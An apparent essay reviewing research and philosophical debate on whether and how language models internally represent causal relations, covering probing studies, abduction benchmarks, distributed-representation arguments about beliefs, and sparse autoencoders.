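They copied the vector at the last token of the source into the base. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector holds a position (second pair), "ale" if it holds the word in the question (Ann), and "pie" if it holds a pointer to the answer (pie).

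All three mattered. When a small Gemma model read lists of 20 groups of three items, position determined the answer if the relevant group was at the beginning or end of the list, but explained only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a causal model that combined all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

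The pointer is necessary because a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the text is "Smoking causes cancer" and the question is "What causes cancer?" The vector for "smoking" can't contain anything about cancer, which comes later. The model therefore can't find the cause by looking for a token that carries a record of the word "cancer". When it reaches "cancer", though, it can store a pointer back to "smoking" and follow it later. If the text is "Cancer is caused by smoking", the token for "smoking" can hold a record of "cancer", and the simpler search works. The wording may therefore change where the model stores a causal fact, and a researcher who finds the fact in one kind of sentence may miss it in the other.

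Models also differ in where they store these records. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order from word identity within the vectors that attention compares to select tokens. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts that change a pairing partway through. Gemma and Llama models both used a small group of attention heads to update the pairing, but the information was clear in both of the compared vectors in Gemma and mainly in one of them in Llama.

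A model could use any of these mechanisms to answer a question about a cause without representing causation. If it can find the right statement and represents that statement's grammar, it can return the subject of "causes" just as it would return the subject of "loves".

### A direct test

*Do Large Language models know who did what to whom?* (2025) looks for a related pair of roles, the one who acts and the one acted upon. It compares pairs of sentences that share these roles with pairs that reverse them, and searches the hidden units and attention heads for anything that distinguishes the two kinds of pair. A test of causal roles could begin the same way, but should continue with edits like those of McCoy and colleagues.

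The researcher would choose events that can plausibly cause each other, such as stress and insomnia, and put each in both roles. Using only sentences of the form "A causes B", she would fit a code for the two roles and calculate the edit that exchanges them. She would then apply that edit to other sentences, changing the later tokens as well as the events themselves. Each guess about what the roles mean predicts a different set of successes:

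| Sentence | Roles are cause and effect | Roles are subject and object | Roles are first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | works | works | works |
| It is B that A causes | works | works | fails |
| Because of A, B happens | works | fails | works |
| B is caused by A | works | fails | fails |

Some events should be kept out of the fitting and used only for testing. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this with tags, estimating them from half of the items and testing them on the other half.

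Even if the edit works on all four sentences, the role could mean just "the first member of an ordered pair" and not "cause". The researcher should therefore try the same edit on "A precedes B" and "A outnumbers B", where editing a code specific to causes should have little effect. She should also ask the model what would happen if someone prevented A. Before the edit, the model should answer that B would become less likely. After the edit, it should answer that B would be unaffected, and that preventing B would make A less likely.

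## What do language models hold internally when they judge or explain causes?

A model that has read "smoking causes cancer" thousands of times can repeat the sentence without representing what would happen if people stopped smoking. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called models that do this "causal parrots". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes the worry that a model's answers look causal but come from tracking surface regularities in text instead of causal evidence.

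One reply is that a model can't predict new text well by repetition alone, so training must teach it something more. Another is to look inside a model while it answers a question where repetition would give the wrong answer.

### What next-word prediction rewards

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) addresses this question with a philosophical argument and includes no experiments on models. It starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference. For example, to find out which of several switches controls a lamp, you flip one switch at a time. As long as nothing else relevant changes, the switch matters if the lamp changes and is irrelevant if it doesn't.

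Pietsch treats each word in a text as a switch and the next word as the lamp. In his example, a model reads four sentences that translate an English word and has to predict how each one ends. The sentences differ only in whether they call the English term a "word" or a "token", which term it is, and which language they translate it into:

| Called a | English term | Language | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
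| word | dog | German | Hund |
| token | dog | German | Hund |
| word | dog | French | chien |
| word | cat | German | Katze |

Comparing the first line with the others shows that "dog" and "German" make a difference to the next word, while "word" doesn't. Pietsch thinks training gradually gets the same result, although a language model doesn't compare sentences this way. A model that ignored "German" would predict at least one of these endings badly, and training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors. He also points out that developers look for varied text and delete repeated sentences, which would make little sense if models learned by counting repetitions.

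This is a good answer to the idea that models only repeat sentences, but a word can make a difference to the next word without naming a cause. In another of Pietsch's examples, rain always makes the street wet, and people wear raincoats 95% of the time when it is wet. He expects training to teach a model to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them would lead to mistakes. That is true if the text also mentions the rain, but if it mentions only the raincoats, a model that ignores them will predict worse.

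The loss that training minimises shows how strong this effect is. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Pietsch shows that this loss is lowest when the model's probability for a word equals how often the word follows in the training text. Suppose a model is trained on medical notes from the invented town, where 90% of the people who take isoniazid have tuberculosis. If it predicts tuberculosis with 90% probability after "isoniazid", its average loss is 0.33. If it instead uses the town's overall rate of 1%, because the drug doesn't cause the disease, its loss is 4.15. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards treating isoniazid as evidence of tuberculosis, regardless of which causes which.

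The experiment with the lamp reveals causes because a person flips the switches. In the medical notes, most of the people who take isoniazid were already ill, so they differ from the others in more than the drug. Pietsch's method requires all other relevant circumstances to stay the same. For language models, he assumes the preceding words contain everything relevant, and he admits that this can fail. He says the method picks up grammar and definitions as well as causes.

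To learn the causal direction, a model needs text that describes interventions, like the text Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network was trained on, or text that states causal relations outright. Even then, it may rely on a correlation instead, as one of Xun's networks often did. Pietsch's argument makes it likely that language models learn much more than how to repeat sentences, but it doesn't show that they distinguish causes from other good predictors.

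### A probe that disagrees with the answer

Ding and Zhang try the second reply. They use CLadder, the benchmark Xun also used, which asks causal questions and supplies the evidence for each in a short story. In 80 of their items the evidence contradicts common sense. For example, a story might say that smoking prevents lung cancer. A model that only repeats what it has read elsewhere should get these items wrong.

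Ding and Zhang tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one model each from Mistral and DeepSeek. All date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small by current standards. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of prompts whose stories agree with common sense. They then applied it, without further training, to stories that contradict common sense. The probes were at least 96.9% accurate, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

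Ding and Zhang conclude that the models often encode the answer the evidence supports but fail to express it, a failure they call causal tongue-tie. If they are right, a wrong answer on a causal benchmark doesn't show that the model lacks the information. That warning is reasonable in general, but in this experiment the probe and the model seem to have been tested on different questions.

The probe learned from pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B, in the same direction as the story, and the other asking whether B causes A. According to an appendix, there were 80 forward and 80 reversed questions. The reported accuracies fit this total, since several models reached 0.994, which is 159 out of 160 and isn't a possible score out of 80. Ding and Zhang scored the models' own answers on only 80 questions, of which 47.5% had "yes" as the right answer. The probe apparently had to distinguish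 forward questions from reversed ones, while the model had to answer the question in the benchmark.

In the smoking example, the causal arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer whether smoking causes the disease or prevents it. A probe that has learned to recognise reversed questions in ordinary stories can therefore do the same in stories that contradict common sense, although the contradiction might mislead the model itself.

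Elsewhere, Ding and Zhang describe pairs that differ in whether one thing causes or prevents another. A probe trained on such pairs might detect only the polarity of the evidence, meaning whether smoking makes cancer more or less likely in the story. Polarity is part of a causal relation, but it is given in the story, so finding it in the activations would show that the model had encoded what it was given, not that it had inferred what follows.

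There are also signs that the probe relies on wording. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a probe separated the two kinds of question with 98.8% accuracy at layer 4, with more than 20 layers left. That is early for a model to have worked out an answer from evidence. When Ding and Zhang trained a probe on one phrasing and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged 67.2% over five phrasings. A probe trained on passive sentences and tested on the original wording scored exactly 50%. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question.

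### What the models got wrong

Common sense doesn't seem to have overridden the evidence in the models' answers either. A model that always followed common sense would get nearly all of these 80 questions wrong, yet most of the models got about half of them right. The DeepSeek model and the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered yes whatever the question, which gives a score of exactly 47.5%. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored only slightly higher on stories that agree with common sense (53.7%) than on those that contradict it (50.0%), so the conflict with common sense can't be the main reason for its failures.

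Ding and Zhang blame the yes-or-no format, because the same model did far better with a different one. It was right 26.3% of the time when asked "Did A cause B?" and 98.8% of the time when choosing between "A → B" and "B → A". In this comparison, however, they count "yes" as the right answer to the first question for every item. If a story says that smoking prevents lung cancer, the ordinary English answer to "Did smoking cause lung cancer?" is no. The choice between arrows avoids this problem because it tests only direction.

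Another of their results suggests that the content of the question mattered more than the format. They again gave the model two lettered options, this time "Yes, A causes B" and "No, A does not cause B", and its accuracy stayed below 40%. Turning the model's own correct choice of arrow into a sentence and adding it to the prompt didn't help either. The model then answered yes in only 11.3% of cases, the same as before.

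Ding and Zhang say that their claim about the probe depends mainly on a better-controlled test. They wrote 24 stories of each of six kinds, including ones where A directly causes B, ones where something else causes both, and ones where A and B only occur together. In the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, both the probe and the model's own answers identified the direct causes perfectly, so this test doesn't show the model failing to express something it represents internally. When Ding and Zhang left two kinds of story out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every question correctly. The model was evidently using information that the probe had missed.

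This last test is the study's best evidence that a language model can distinguish a direct cause from a common cause when a story provides the information. The evidence comes from the model's answers, though, and the probe adds little to it.

### Copying a cause or copying an answer

Ding and Zhang also intervened on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found the main direction along which the activations for paired questions differ, erased it, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the next word for each question in a pair. The difference between these probabilities fell by 96.3% in 30 pairs, while erasing a random direction left it almost unchanged.

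The direction clearly affects the output. However, Ding and Zhang chose it because it captures the difference between such questions, and they erased it in the last layer, after which little computation remains, so it is not surprising that the outputs became similar. They also tried LEACE, which removes all the information that a linear probe could use to predict a label. This reduced the difference by only 21.6%. LEACE should have had a larger effect if that information caused the different outputs, so the direction that affects the output may not be the one that the probe uses.

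Next, they set only the activations' value along this direction to its average for stories that agree with common sense. The answers didn't change detectably, even when they pushed the value two standard deviations further. But the averages for the two kinds of story were close, at 26.25 and 24.09, and the test could detect only changes of about ten percentage points or more. A more informative test would copy the value from the reversed question, which should change a yes to a no if the direction carries the causal relation.

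Finally, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the entire activation at the last token with one from a different question, which had a story that agreed with common sense and which the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57.1%). Activations from random questions corrected 13 (31.0%).

Ding and Zhang see this as evidence that the activation contains enough information to correct the answer. But they replaced the activation after the last layer, at the position from which the model produces its answer. Nothing from the original question can affect the output after that, so the model gives the answer to the other question. When the only answers are yes and no, the answer to an unrelated question will be right about half the time. The 95% interval for their result, 42.9% to 71.4%, is consistent with this explanation. The random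 activations probably did worse because this model answers yes too often. Most of its mistakes are wrong yeses, and a random activation will usually produce another yes.

None of these interventions shows that the model had a correct causal relation that it failed to express. Swapping at an earlier layer would be a better test, because later layers could then combine the copied relation with the question.

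### An illness that the prompt never names

In these experiments, the story supplies both the cause and the effect. Abduction also requires thinking of a cause that nobody has mentioned. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a case closer to abduction. They gave a model information about a patient and asked it to suggest a further question that would help with the diagnosis. A Korean blog post, *의학분야에서의 모델 활용* ("Using the model in medicine"), quotes the central passage.

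The model was most likely to suggest asking about "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are important signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Although the prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", several features that usually respond to texts about this illness were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself.

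This includes more of the parts of an abduction than Thagard and Litt's simulation did. The model receives findings that need an explanation, represents an illness that would explain them, and suggests asking about another effect of the illness. The simulated network stopped as soon as it found a matching cause, without the further check a doctor would make.

The same features could also come from association alone. Texts that describe this patient's findings often mention preeclampsia, and texts about preeclampsia often mention visual disturbances. A network could follow these links from the findings to the illness and then to another symptom without representing that the illness causes any of them. Suppressing the preeclampsia features would test whether they affect which symptom the model asks about. If they do, the model should ask about a symptom of another illness, but it would do so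 whether the links were causal or associative.

To separate the two, a researcher could give the model another explanation for the same finding. Suppose 10% of the patients on a ward have tuberculosis, and all of them have a bottle of isoniazid on their bedside table. Visitors also leave a bottle on 10% of the bedside tables, regardless of who has tuberculosis. If you see a bottle, the probability that the patient has tuberculosis is 53% (0.10 divided by 0.19). If you then learn that a visitor left one there, the probability falls back to 10%, because the visitor already explains the bottle.

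If a network only adds up associations, a sentence about a visitor with isoniazid should activate its tuberculosis features more strongly, because "isoniazid" is another word that goes with tuberculosis. If the features for the patient's tuberculosis became weaker instead, that would be evidence that the model treats the disease as an explanation. The researcher would have to make sure that those features concern the patient and not the visitor. The same test would work for preeclampsia, using a second illness that accounts for the same findings.

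### Forming a hypothesis and choosing one

One suggestive case doesn't show how language models usually find explanations, and few researchers have looked inside them to see how they do it. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on abduction in language models up to February 2026, including more than 60 main papers. They divide abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting the best one, which is close to Thagard's distinction between forming and accepting a hypothesis. They list a "limited mechanistic understanding of abductive processes" as a gap and recommend looking for the circuits that distinguish abduction from other kinds of inference. Mohammadpour and Franke's work on small networks, published after the survey's cutoff, begins to address selection but not generation.

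There is much more evidence about how well models perform. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 50 problems from each of 27 existing datasets. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and several small enough to run locally.

Models were much better at choosing an explanation than at producing one. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes, they chose the right answer 82.8% of the time but produced an acceptable explanation only 47.5% of the time. On ART, which asks what happened between two events, the figures were 84.5% and 38.2%. Guessing accounts for part of the gap. With two options, a model that knew the answer to 65.6% of the questions and guessed on the rest would also score 82.8%. The scoring may account for more, because another language model judged each explanation against a reference answer. An event can have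 several good explanations, and the judge might reject one that differs from the reference.

The problems most like a doctor's work were even harder. In these, the model had to ask for information or received it a little at a time.

| Task | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| diagnose a simulated patient (MedQDx) | 28.8% | 40% |
| diagnose in an oral examination (VivaBench) | 34.2% | 58% |
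| find the fault in a cloud computing system (Cloud-OpsBench) | 2.8% | 10% |
| name the group behind a cyberattack (AthenaBench) | 19.8% | 44% |

These scores probably underestimate what current models can do. For these tasks, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't switch it off. They also ran each problem only once.

The models' questions became less useful as a case went on. The share that the judge considered relevant to the right answer fell from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of the fall comes from case selection, since hard cases last longer. The measure may also be unfair to good diagnosticians, because they ask some questions to rule out other illnesses, and the judge could mark these as irrelevant.

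A model's written reasoning is of limited use for finding out how it reached its explanation. The researchers rightly treat this reasoning as part of the output, not a record of internal computation. Across three models, the share of reasoning steps that moved from evidence towards a hypothesis, as in textbook abduction, was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers (0.70 and 0.69). The correct explanation stayed under consideration more often in successful cases (0.36 against 0.16), but that is partly another way of measuring success.

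### When new evidence doesn't change the answer

In the cyberattack problems, the models received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and had to name the attacker after each turn. In 314 of the 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. Of the 86 runs in which it changed its answer, only 7 went from wrong to right, and 2 went from right to wrong. Changing more often didn't help in itself, since the smallest Qwen model changed its answer in almost half of its runs and never found the right attacker.

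The researchers conclude that models stick with the explanation they form from the first evidence. But a model that has learned nothing about the right group can't switch to it, however much evidence it gets. The first turn may also contain the best clues, since each case begins with the attacker's profile and motives. In that case, it would be reasonable to keep the same answer when the later evidence fits several groups equally well.

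Looking inside the models could help decide between these explanations. Several, including the Gemma and Qwen models, have public weights, so researchers could record their activations after each turn. They would need to find features for the rival groups and check that these respond to evidence about a group as well as to its name. If the features for the right group grew stronger while the model kept naming another, that would be better evidence of an unexpressed conclusion than the experiments on tongue-tie provide. If those features did not change after a decisive clue, the model would have failed to use the evidence. Strengthening the features for the right group should change both the name the model gives and its prediction of what the next piece of evidence will show.

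## Does distributed coding prevent reading causal beliefs one at a time?

Strengthening a model's features for one group of attackers is informative only if those features can change without changing the rest of what the model has learned. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks have no separate states that can change independently in this way. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, nobody has ever believed anything, including that smoking causes cancer.

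### No place for a belief

Ramsey and colleagues start from what people ordinarily assume about beliefs. If Alice quits smoking because she believes that smoking causes cancer, her belief has a content and helps cause her to quit. It is also separate from her other beliefs. She could forget it without forgetting anything else, or she could hold it and still quit only to save money. They call these assumptions propositional modularity.

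They illustrate it with an example about Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used.

Some older models of memory fit this picture because they give each proposition its own node in a diagram, so you can delete one and leave the others, or see which nodes a search activated. For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight input units code an animal and the last eight code an attribute, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for ten true statements and below 0.1 for six false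 ones.

Network A has 73 weights and biases if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual. For "dogs have fur", 41 of them affect the answer, since weights from inactive input units contribute nothing. Of these, 33 also affect the answer for "dogs have paws". No weight is dedicated to a single statement, so Ramsey and colleagues say it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular statement played a part in an answer.

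They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra statement. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues see nothing else in common between them. "Believes that dogs have fur" would therefore not pick out a real psychological kind. If the best models of human memory turn out to be like this, then beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether the best models will be like this.

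### One rule for sixteen statements

The input codes suggest another reason why Network A might lack a separate state for each statement. The codes for scales, fins and gills each have two active units, those for fur, paws and legs have four, and the code for fleas has six. We can add 4 to this number for fish, which the network can detect because the third input unit is active only for them.

| Statement | Total | Right answer |
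|---|---|---|
| dogs or cats have scales, fins or gills | 2 | false |
| dogs or cats have fur, paws or legs | 4 | true |
| dogs or cats have fleas | 6 | true |
| fish have scales, fins or gills | 6 | true |
| fish have legs | 8 | false |
| fish have fleas | 10 | false |

A statement is true exactly when its total is from 4 to 7. Even "fish have eggs" fits this rule, with a total of 7. One weighted sum with two cut-offs is therefore enough to classify all seventeen statements, and a network could do this with two hidden units.

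This rule would also explain why Network A answered yes to "cats have legs" and no to "cats have scales", though neither statement was in its training. Ramsey and colleagues don't say what the hidden units compute, so the network may have learned something else. But if it did learn the rule, a researcher looking for sixteen separate beliefs would find none, because the network had learned a single rule instead. Networks A and B could then have something in common after all, since both might compute the same total with different weights.

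### Looking for beliefs elsewhere

Some critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation over the hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other statements can produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. For example, you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you haven't thought about it today.

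The critics could say instead that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce an activation pattern when given the right input. These dispositions do last, but in Network A they all arise from the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one disposition helped produce an answer while another played no part.

Egan (*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, 1995) thinks the argument fails at an earlier step. A representation can have effects without occupying its own part of the network, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument that distributed representations have no effects. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with its own effect, although the molecules that make it up may have no single role in biochemistry. The example is odd because biochemists know exactly which change in the gene causes the disease,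 but her general point doesn't depend on it. She also sees no reason why lasting beliefs and the beliefs at work in a particular decision should have the same kind of basis. Symbolic models have the same difficulty, since they can't store a separate sentence for everything a person believes.

Egan is right that something spread over many weights can still have effects. But to read beliefs one at a time, we also have to distinguish each belief's effects from those of the others stored in the same weights. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) claim to have a network where this is possible. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

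Four weights are enough to show how this could work. Let the input for smoking be (1, 1) and the input for rain (1, −1). The output for cancer is (3, 1) and the output for floods is (1, −3). Each row in this table gives the weights into one output unit:

| | Original weights | After deleting "smoking causes cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| First output unit | 2, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Second output unit | −1, 2 | −1.5, 1.5 |

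With the original weights, smoking gives (2 + 1, −1 + 2), which is cancer, and rain gives (2 − 1, −1 − 2), which is floods. Both calculations use all four weights. With the new weights, smoking gives (0, 0) and rain still gives (1, −3). All four weights have changed, but the network has lost only the association between smoking and cancer.

The example also shows how an association can be idle, meaning that it has no effect on the answer for a given input. The original weights are the sum of a part for smoking and a part for rain, and the last column shows the part for rain. When the input is smoking, that part contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to one output unit and −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 to the other. The association between rain and floods is therefore idle, even though every weight that stores it is in use.

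Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase just that sentence. They wanted critics to show that networks like theirs were likely to have such a code, and a hand-built example can't do that.

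A later reply to Forster and Saidel was that no feature of their model is both truly discrete and truly distributed. One could say the same of the four weights. If we rotate the input space so that one axis represents smoking and the other rain, each association gets its own column of weights, and the code becomes local. Whatever we call the code, this helps anyone trying to read a network, because the right rotation separates the associations. We would need experiments to find out whether trained networks allow such a rotation.

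### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to identify which belief caused an action without looking for a separate state for each belief. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, if you dial 999 after seeing a car crash, you wouldn't have called without believing there was a crash, but you would have called even if you didn't believe that cats have fur.

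In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies that this test fails when a second belief would have led to the same conclusion without the first. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because he believed the train was out of service. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train had no role.

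A researcher can test a network more carefully than anyone can test Clouseau. She can remove the information about the train while holding the activations that carry the information about the hotel at their values from the original run, when they were idle. If the network no longer concludes that the butler is lying, it was relying on the train. This test requires her to locate both pieces of information, but neither needs its own units. Stich's objection therefore counts against Clark's simple test, but there may still be a fact about which information the network used, which a more careful test could find.

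By then Stich had also come to doubt eliminativism, the view that beliefs don't exist. Beliefs could exist even if common sense is wrong about them. Astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Stich suspects that there is no correct theory of how wrong common sense must be about beliefs for them not to exist, so eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. That would settle little for interpretability, where we want to know whether a researcher can read or change one causal relation at a time, whether or not it counts as a belief.

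### Exact symbols or approximate ones

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* by pointing out that anyone who can think that smoking causes stress can also think that stress causes smoking. This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbol system, because both thoughts have the same parts in different positions. They argued that we can't explain why the two abilities go together if a network lacks such parts, and that a network with them merely implements a symbol system. Psychologists could then describe the symbols and leave the network to people who study how the symbols are physically implemented.

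Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that connectionists had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if valid, would prove something demonstrably false. He says they made this mistake because they underestimated how much distributed codes differ from local ones.

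Smolensky accepted that thoughts have structure but denied that networks merely implement symbols. He compared symbolic models to classical mechanics, which works well in many cases, and connectionist models to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate and covers more. On this view, saying that "the network represents smoking as the cause" can be a good approximation, but an exact account would describe activations and weights.

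Ramsey and colleagues apply their eliminativist argument only to networks meant as models of psychology. If a network is just hardware for symbols, beliefs can be among the symbols. They also think Smolensky begs the question by comparing symbolic models to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics, since quantum mechanics did not clearly abolish the things that classical mechanics described. They prefer to compare symbolic models to the caloric theory, which explained heat as a fluid that does not exist.

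The dispute affects how accurately a researcher can read a network. If the network implements symbols exactly, smoking has the same vector in every causal statement, and a researcher who has found that vector can recognise it anywhere. Smolensky thought that context changes the vector. In his example, coffee has a somewhat different pattern in each situation that involves it. Similarly, "smoking" might be (1, 0.4) in "smoking causes cancer", where the smoke goes into the lungs, and (1, −0.4) in "smoking causes house fires", where the lit end matters. A researcher who looks for the average, (1, 0), will recognise smoking in both statements but miss a difference that the network may need to find the right effect.

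The results of McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues are consistent with the view that a symbolic description closely approximates the model's code. Their equation uses one fixed vector for each item and one for each role, and edits based on it changed GPT-OSS's answers as intended about nine times in ten. We can't tell from the failures who was right, because they could mean either that the model's code is only roughly symbolic or that the researchers' list of roles was slightly wrong.

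### More features than dimensions

Philosophers used "superposition" before interpretability researchers gave it a narrower meaning. Under van Gelder's 1991 definition, reported in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, two concepts are superposed if the same resources represent both, which can be a matter of degree. By this definition, the associations for smoking and rain are superposed in the four weights, even though the network has enough dimensions to keep them separate. In work on language models, the word refers to the overlap that results when a network has more features than dimensions.

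Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that changing one feature must then affect the reading of some others.

Suppose a network has two units and three features: smoking along (1, 0), cancer along (−0.5, 0.87) and causation along (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

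| Active features | Activation | Smoking | Cancer | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| smoking and cancer | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we treat negative readings as zero, the first two rows correctly show which features are active, though the second shows them at half strength. When all three features are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none are. A network can therefore store extra features this way only if few of them are active at once.

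Features interfere less in larger spaces, for the same reason as in Plate's code. If their directions are random in a 4,096-dimensional space, fifty active features of strength 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.11 to the reading of another feature.

A researcher doesn't know a trained network's feature directions in advance. Sparse autoencoders try to learn them from a large collection of activations. The first half of the autoencoder multiplies an activation *x* by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. This gives a list of feature strengths *f*, usually much longer than *x*. The second half multiplies each strength by a learned direction of length 1 and adds the results, often with a constant vector, to get a reconstruction *x̂*. A standard version adjusts both halves to minimise

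‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The learned directions are called a dictionary. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. McCoy and colleagues mention a well-known example from 2024, in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened that component to make a language model bring up the bridge repeatedly.

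### A list without an arrow

If a sparse autoencoder worked perfectly on the sentence "smoking causes cancer" and listed three active features, for smoking, cancer and causation, it would list the same three for "cancer causes smoking". A reader who had only the list could tell that the text was about a causal relation between smoking and cancer, but not which was supposed to cause the other.

If the activation is just the sum of three vectors, it doesn't encode the causal direction at that token and layer. If the network has bound the events to roles, the activation does encode the causal direction, but the three features don't express it. The information might then be in another feature that nobody has named correctly, or in the difference between the activation and its reconstruction.

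A dictionary can also include the direction of causation. The matrix for "smoking causes cancer" is the sum of one matrix for smoking as cause and another for cancer as effect, and an autoencoder could learn a feature for each. But if the same vector also contains "rain causes floods", the autoencoder would list two causes and two effects without showing which cause goes with which effect.

Such a dictionary would also hide how the network constructs its code. For example, a model might compute "smoking as cause" from a vector for smoking and a vector for cause. A researcher who has the cause vector could then combine it with a vector for insomnia to work out how the model represents "insomnia as cause". With only a dictionary of combinations, the researcher would have to find that feature separately.

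The evidence from 2026 is indirect. McCoy and colleagues group sparse autoencoders with methods that treat an activation as a sum of concept vectors. Their edits moved words from one grammatical role to another in GPT-OSS, and a plain sum of word features cannot represent such a change. So a dictionary with features only for words would miss information the model uses. They did not measure whether trained autoencoders learn features for combinations of word and role, or whether those features cover causes.

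A direct test would use events that appear equally often as cause and as effect. The researcher would name the features using some events and phrasings, then give a reader only the names and strengths of the features active for new sentences. If the reader could reliably identify the cause, the dictionary would have captured the direction of causation. If the reader couldn't, but a probe could using the full activation, the activation would contain that information but the named features would not.

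### Two dictionaries for one network

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which features a network has, because different dictionaries can reproduce the same activation exactly. One dictionary might describe the matrix for "smoking causes cancer" with the two features just mentioned, and another with a single feature for the whole statement.

The penalty in the formula is lower for the second dictionary, though both dictionaries are equally accurate. The matrices for "smoking as cause" and "cancer as effect" each have length 1 and are at right angles, so their sum has length √2, or about 1.41. The first dictionary needs two features of strength 1 to represent that sum, for a total strength of 2, while the second needs one feature of strength 1.41. This difference comes from the researcher's formula and would be the same whichever parts the network actually used.

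What a dictionary's features represent also depends on its size. There are far more pairs of events than single events, so a small dictionary is more likely to have features for parts of statements, while a large one has room for features for whole statements.

We can sometimes choose between dictionaries by testing them on combinations left out of the fitting, as McCoy and colleagues did. If the first dictionary's features also describe a new statement well, such as "smoking causes insomnia", it is the better account. Other differences between dictionaries don't change any prediction about the network. For example, a researcher can describe a point by the values of its two units or by the sum and difference of those values.

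Gao and colleagues identify a more troublesome ambiguity in steering vectors, which is that different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between activations. In the two-unit example, adding smoking changes the activations by (1, 0). Removing both cancer and causation has the same effect, since subtracting their vectors gives (0.5 + 0.5, −0.87 + 0.87), so you can't tell from the vector alone whether smoking was added or the other two were removed.

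Gao and colleagues use this to explain why the same steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others. They report that experiments with 100 concepts and several models consistently support this explanation. Their concepts are contrasts such as male and female, so the experiments don't test relations. Their limit also applies to someone trying to predict the outcome from the difference vector without knowing how its concepts combine. A researcher with access to the model can add the vector, run the model and observe the result.

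Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a network nevertheless has one correct explanation. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate states also match the network's activations at each layer. The distinction is useful for Network A because a list of sixteen answers and the rule with the total give the same outputs on the training statements but reach them by different steps, and only the rule gives an answer for "cats have legs".

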